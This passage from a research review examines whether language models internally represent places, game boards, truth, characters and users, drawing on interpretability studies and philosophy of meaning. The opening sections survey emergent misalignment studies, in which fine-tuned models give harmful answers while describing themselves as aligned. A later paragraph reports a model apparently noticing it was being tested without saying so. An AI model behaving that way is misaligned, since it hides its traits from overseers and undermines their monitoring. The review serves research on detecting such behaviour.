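The shared direction was also less general than it seemed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions from versions of Olmo 3.1 32B fine-tuned on different data. The directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction increased them to 15.3%.

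Li and colleagues propose that fine-tuning affects a model's answer to a question more strongly if the question resembles the training data. They measured the distance between the original model's activations for each of 822 questions and its average activations for the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful for questions at a greater distance. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of models and training data, using the best layer in each. Without fine-tuning, it was −0.07. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning can predict how well aligned its answers are afterwards.

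The form of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues wrote the same content once as advice and once as code, and the code version produced 52.5% less misalignment on average.

They then compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of giving the original models an evil persona. One was an instruction to be evil, and the other was a prompt with eight evil answers. The table shows the correlation between distance and harmfulness:

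| | Fine-tuning | Evil instruction | Evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from switching to an evil persona. In Olmo, the evil instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. The two prompting methods also differ greatly from each other, though both are supposed to produce the same persona. The results do count against a complete switch to a villain who is equally evil everywhere, but they are compatible with a partial change, in which the model gives malicious characters more weight in situations like those in training. Distance helps predict where the misalignment will appear, but not what the model has learned.

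### One character or several

If fine-tuning selects a character, the model's various answers should fit together. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of bad answers. They asked each version 350 questions, ten times each, and counted those that received at least one harmful answer. They also gave it descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled:

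| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models also had to pick out their own answers from pairs. The model trained on financial advice recognised 99% of its harmful answers. The model trained on insecure code recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its harmful ones.

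The persona selection model can accommodate this, because a saboteur who hides security holes in code would also claim to be trustworthy. But it is hard to see why bad legal advice would suggest a secretive character while bad medical advice suggests an open one. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can change the traits behind harmful answers without changing those behind the model's self-description. In their preliminary analysis, the directions for the two sets of traits were almost at right angles.

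Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effects of character and content. They trained two small models on either incorrect advice or answers written in an evil character. The evil answers led to much more misalignment, while incorrect advice had almost no effect on a strict measure of malicious intent. This is weaker evidence for the effect of character than it appears, because the evil answers also contained more openly malicious text for the models to imitate.

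Fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente had models answer a questionnaire about morality as 100 different personas. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its answers for the same persona also varied more from one attempt to the next. In Qwen3, the activations for 1,000 personas differed along fewer dimensions after training on insecure code. Much of the change in the questionnaire answers also occurred with secure code, so what the examples imply about their author cannot explain all of it. But insecure code changed the answers further, which one would not expect if training only gave the Assistant a worse character and left the others intact.

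*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still treats the cause of the broad effect as an open question, partly because the existing explanations cannot be tested against each other. One way to separate them would be to keep the requests and insecure answers the same and vary only a note about who wrote the code. The note could attribute it to a first-week trainee or to an employee later convicted of sabotage. If the model infers a character, only the saboteur's code should make it hostile, while the trainee's should make it careless. If harmful output spreads without inference about an author, the note should make little difference.

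## What the cases share and what counts as a representation

The table compares the main cases. Where nobody has calculated a floor, the second column gives the nearest comparison.

| Supposed content | Readable above a floor? | Did an intervention work? | Did it hold in new settings? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Barely above word co-occurrence | Not tried | Slightly, in rotated worlds | BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA; GPT-3 |
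| Places | Above spelling, except in New York | Weak evidence from single neurons | Partly, for left-out countries | Llama 2, 7B to 70B, base |
| Release dates | Well above spelling | Yes, but only on three works | Yes, for left-out decades | Llama 2, 7B to 70B, base |
| Othello board | Yes, 92% of the headroom | Yes | Yes, on boards no game can produce | Small network trained only on moves |
| Manhattan streets | Accurate, floor unknown | Yes | Partly, on detours | Network trained only on random routes |
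| Objects in texts | Clearly in games, modestly in protocols | Yes, in protocols | Little evidence | BART, T5 |
| Characters' beliefs | Slightly | Yes | Partly, from beliefs to actions | 7B to 405B, post-trained |
| Truth of statements | Yes, across unrelated topics | Yes | Not in some role-played conversations | Llama 2, 13B and 70B; Gemma 3 27B |
| Author of an invented article | No, the statements reveal the type | Yes | Not tried | Small recurrent network |
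| Attitude of a review | Barely above short word sequences | Yes | Yes, from products to films | Recurrent network trained on reviews |
| Chess player's strength | Above an untrained network | Yes | Yes, after random openings | Small network trained only on chess |
| Politicians' outlook | Perhaps no more than party | Yes | Partly, for news outlets and foreign parties | Three 7B models, post-trained |
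| Chatbot users' traits | No better than the wording | Yes | Poorly, from stated to unstated traits | 7B to 13B, mostly post-trained |
| Character behind training examples | No comparable test | Yes | Depends on the training data | GPT-4o and open models |

The evidence is strongest for the Othello board, because researchers know its exact state after every move and can test edits to the model against it. They can't do this for an author's beliefs, because ordinary text seldom records them.

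The two claims have different gaps in their evidence. For colours and places, probes find some information beyond simple cues, but there is little evidence that models use it. For authors and users, nearly every intervention worked, but the probes found little beyond what was already clear from the wording. The interventions may have worked partly because it is easy to steer a model towards a kind of author. A direction that encodes only tone or vocabulary will also make a review angrier or a statement more conservative. An intervention is more convincing if the hypothesis predicts a change that a cruder feature would not produce, such as a particular set of legal moves, or the answer "beer" when neither story makes it correct.

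Many results also held only partly in new settings. A model may represent the same property differently in different kinds of text, or researchers may have found directions that mix the property with something specific to their examples. More varied examples help reduce this mixing, as they did for the truth directions.

### The octopus

Someone could accept all the positive results in the table and still deny that an LLM represents Rome or coconuts. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument for denying it in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts B off and answers A in B's place.

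The octopus can keep up small talk. But if a bear attacks A, and A asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus has no way to connect the signals to bears or sticks, because it has never encountered either. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

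Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but this doesn't refute the octopus argument, because they have read a great deal about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Williams points out that the argument is about understanding language, not internal representations. But it raises the same problem for representations, since a text-only model encounters the word "coconut" but never a coconut.

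One reply, which Millière and Buckner review, draws on Saul Kripke's theory of names. A person can refer to a physicist by name while knowing almost nothing about them, because a chain of earlier uses leads back to someone who named the physicist. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that an LLM's words could refer in the same way, if the model counts as part of the community that uses them. Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as others did, and it is unclear whether an LLM can intend anything. Other philosophers drop this requirement or argue that training serves the same purpose. Either way, the reply is about the model's words, so it would apply equally to a model with no map of any kind in its activations.

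Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. The phrase "perpetual motion machine", for example, is meaningful although no such machine exists. Text contains plenty of evidence about these roles, so a model could learn them without seeing or touching anything. But the original theory of conceptual roles included links to perception and action, which a text-only model lacks. Also, if meaning depends on the whole network of concepts, changing one part could change every meaning.

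### Matching a structure and using the match

A third reply appeals to the kind of resemblance that a map has to a city. Williams applies a theory of representation developed by Nicholas Shea and other philosophers. It requires a way of pairing internal states with things in the world that preserves relations. If f pairs each state with a thing, then for any two states a and b,

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)),

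where R is a relation between states, such as being close together in activation space, and S is a relation between things, such as being close together on the ground. Rats have brain cells that are each most active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain runs through these links in advance to find the shortest way to a goal.

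The match alone is not enough because matches are everywhere. The distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog would not represent the asteroids. The system must also exploit the match. Williams divides this into two requirements:

- The system's processing must be sensitive to the relations between its states.
- Its success at some task must depend on how well those relations match the relations between the things.

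Jack Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence on the first requirement. They took the vector that a model adds to its activations when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it in other prompts. This produced "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The edit had no effect in 37% of cases, but the model evidently relies to some extent on a relation that many country-capital pairs share.

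The map of cities is a good test of the second requirement. In *More than Correlation* (2023), Chen, Gan and colleagues fitted probes for latitude and longitude to two language models, then pushed a city's activations towards or away from the position that was correct according to the probe. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only a little. The models therefore seem to use something the probes found.

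Williams has two reservations. First, as with the maps in Llama 2, the match that the edit disrupted might be with similar texts rather than with geography. To find out, researchers would have to adjust the activations to fit either the map or how often names appear together more closely, and compare the effects. This comparison is possible only where the two differ. For example, people often mention Australia together with Sydney, although Canberra is the capital.

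Second, the researchers counted true answers as successes, but the two models had learned only to predict text. Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. "Warsaw" would then be a false answer, but still the best prediction of what people write. According to Williams, a system's training determines which standard applies. Text prediction rewards the probable word, even if it is false. But human raters may prefer an answer because it is true, so a model trained on their ratings can have the task of giving true answers.

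Training history also helps explain how a representation can be wrong. Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog that snaps at flies and sometimes at bees. If the brain state behind the snap represented whatever causes it, the state would mean "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. If the state instead has the function of detecting flies, because detecting flies helped the frog's ancestors survive, then it is wrong when a bee triggers it. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that post-training can give an LLM's activations functions of this kind that are directed at the world.

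Oddly, this means that the same pattern of activations, with the same effects, might be about text in a base model and about cities in the assistant built from it. But Williams allows that a base model could use a representation of the real capitals as a step towards predicting text, even text by someone who gets them wrong. It would start from the facts and then adjust its prediction for the writer's mistakes.

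By this theory, nobody has yet shown that Llama 2 represents where cities are. The evidence for Othello-GPT is stronger, because the edits worked even for impossible boards. No statistics of past games could correspond to those boards, so the model's moves must depend on how its internal state corresponds to the board's structure.

### Robust behaviour and world models

Yetman sets a somewhat different standard. An internal state R of a system represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

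1. R carries information about z.
2. The system can exploit this information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman measures the information that z carries about R as I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z), where H(R) is the uncertainty about R and H(R|z) is the uncertainty that remains once z is known. Almost any two things carry some information about each other, so whether something counts as a representation depends mostly on the other conditions. For example, a map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but people don't use that information to navigate.

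Unlike Shea, Yetman looks for robust behaviour and does not require it to succeed. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but they still have a map of the city. By this standard, there is a good case that the taxi model trained on random walks represents the streets, but not that the one trained on shortest routes does, because it coped badly with detours. Yetman considers the four conditions jointly sufficient but does not insist that each is necessary, so the second model could fail one and still have a representation. The conditions also leave open whether an LLM represents the world or only features of text.

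The term "world model" can require still more. Millière and Buckner's minimal definition is a representation that preserves the structure of the environment and affects behaviour, which Othello-GPT appears to have. A stricter definition also requires the model to be coherent as a whole, and it is doubtful that Othello-GPT meets this condition if it relies on a bag of heuristics. The strictest requires the system to plan by using the model to simulate possible futures before it acts. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT does this. It was trained to make legal moves rather than to win, so learning to plan would have been of little use.

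### Meaning without representation

Some philosophers think an account of meaning shouldn't start with representation. Robert Brandom's inferentialism explains the meaning of a sentence by what follows from it and what it follows from, according to the norms of a community. From "this is an apple", people may infer "this is a fruit" without first consulting a general rule. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that this theory suits LLMs. The models learn such inferences from use, and the training text doesn't mark which sentences are true by definition ("all bachelors are unmarried") and which depend on facts ("brown cows are dangerous"). They conclude that LLMs process language without representing an external world, and that truth for an LLM is a matter of consensus.

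Their account of truth fits some of the evidence. A small model trained on a coherent false rule did not prefer the true one, and the truth directions in Llama 2 may track common opinion. But they argue mostly from how LLMs are built and trained, and Othello-GPT shows that this does not rule out internal representations. Inferentialism could still be right about what gives words their meaning, which is a separate question from what a network's activations contain.

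### Whose belief?

A representation of a fact is not yet a belief. In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, which Millière and Buckner summarise:

- Accuracy: the state should track the truth.
- Coherence: it should respect logic, for instance by not marking both a statement and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work across different subjects.
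- Use: the model should rely on it when it produces its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein found that existing methods did not meet this standard. The truth directions in Llama 2 come fairly close to meeting it for short, uncontroversial statements. Uniformity is the main problem, because role play reversed the probe in Gemma 3 on some subjects but not on others.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think such internal evidence is unnecessary. They argue that people naturally describe chatbots as answering questions, and that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so anyone who accepts the description should also attribute beliefs to chatbots. But this doesn't settle whether the beliefs belong to the model or to a character it plays, because a character in a play also answers questions.

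Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds develop that comparison in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They suggest that a chatbot's words come from a character the model plays, and that words such as "believes" apply to the character, much as they apply to a person in a story. Their example is a guessing game in which the model has supposedly thought of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all its previous replies. The model had not settled on an object, although the character spoke as if it had. A model that first wrote down its choice where the user could not read it would not have this problem.

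On this view, the reversed probe in Gemma 3 would reflect what the character believes. But a model can also use a fact that its character denies, for example when it continues a text by someone who believes the Earth is flat. If a model has any beliefs of its own, the best candidates are facts it uses in this way.

Researchers could test whether a belief belongs to the model or to the character it is playing. They could edit a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, while the model plays an honest guide, and then have it play other characters, including a liar. If the belief belongs to the model, the guide should name the new city and the liar should avoid naming it. If each character has separate beliefs, the edit should not affect the liar.

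Shanahan would probably still not call the result a belief. Arai and Tsugawa quote a 2024 paper in which Shanahan denies that the model itself has any notion of truth, because it cannot use such concepts as people do. People can check a claim by looking and then change their minds. Requiring this ability is a stricter standard than Herrmann and Levinstein's, and probes alone cannot show whether a model meets it. The objection is weaker for assistants that search the web or run code and correct their answers accordingly, though in that case the whole system, rather than the network, may meet the standard.

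### Readable before it is used

Both Williams and Yetman require that the system can use the information it carries. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, a paper from September 2026, asks when in training a model begins to use information that a probe can read. Xun took six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training, and gave them four kinds of narrow task. For each model and point, Xun measured

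- how well a linear probe could read the relevant variable from the activations;
- how well the model's own output distinguished right answers from wrong ones;
- how much the output changed when Xun added the probe's direction to the activations, compared with random directions of the same size.

The probes were almost perfect (an AUC of at least 0.99) at the first point measured, after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. The outputs improved much more slowly, and the largest model's AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over the whole of training. The edits had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, they made the answers worse. They helped only once, in the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000. If the scores followed a normal distribution, chance alone would produce about two clear effects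 among 48.

The edits had no clear effect at any point after step 8,000, so the study shows that information can be readable without the model using it in this form. It does not show that the model starts using the information later, although the paper's subtitle states that representations become readable before they become causal. The study does show a delay between the probe's success and the model's own answers.

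The model may also use the variable in a way that these edits miss. Marks and Tegmark found that directions from logistic regression, the kind of probe Xun used, often changed a model's answers less than directions calculated as the difference between two averages. The probes were also nearly perfect very early in training, when a network that has hardly learned anything may just be passing on features of the prompt. A baseline score calculated from the prompts would show how much of the probes' score is due to training. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a probe's direction can be used to control a model.

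### From small models to the strongest

Most of the models in the table are small by current standards, and many are several years old, largely because researchers need a model's activations for probes and edits, and companies seldom share these for their best models. Outsiders can usually study those models only through their answers.

Some of the evidence is stronger in larger models. Larger versions of Llama 2 had better maps, and GPT-4 was better than weaker models at predicting what a mistaken character would do. But size can also make internal information harder to interpret. The reversal of the truth probe was strong in the largest Gemma 3 model and slight in the smallest. A larger model may therefore represent more than results from a 7B model suggest, but a probe may read it less reliably.

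*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature that Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. The feature responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and reaches its highest activity only for that bridge. When Templeton's team fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

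Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model exploits the feature, as Williams and Yetman require. It shows that the feature affects the output, but not that the feature helps the model succeed at a task, since the model only calls itself a bridge. A test closer to what Williams asks for would remove the feature and check whether the model gets worse at questions about the bridge but not about other landmarks.

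A newer method translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. In Claude models up to Opus 4.6, the descriptions included traits of the user that the context implied, such as gender or occupation. They also helped reveal cases in which Opus 4.6 appeared to recognise that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

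This is some of the most direct evidence that a recent commercial model carries information about its user. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions. The translator is also a full language model, so, like a nonlinear probe, it might itself infer the occupation from traces of the user's wording. Edits are again the natural way to check this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did use other methods to confirm their main case studies.

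Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by splitting them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and by December 2026 the team had shifted most of its attention to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on it, but the team does not consider it reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such translation is also becoming more necessary, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

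Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also announces a move away from ambitious reverse engineering. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, methods that had worked on very simple models failed on real ones. Different teams found different features in the same model, and a feature that seemed to stand for God could also respond to any text that conveyed awe.

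Some recent results are more promising for interpreting single neurons. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3 32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. The audits behind this figure are preliminary, and thezvi's *I Can See Everything* warns against comparing it directly with much lower estimates from earlier work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons in open models steer behaviour about as well as directions that researchers have to train. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

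The claims in the table do not require a complete account of any model. To show that a current assistant infers a user's education and uses it, a developer could measure how well the user's wording alone predicts education, compare a probe's accuracy with that baseline, and then edit the model's internal representation of the user's education while leaving the conversation unchanged. The edit should change the level and detail of the answers but not their facts, unless the model gives less educated users worse information.
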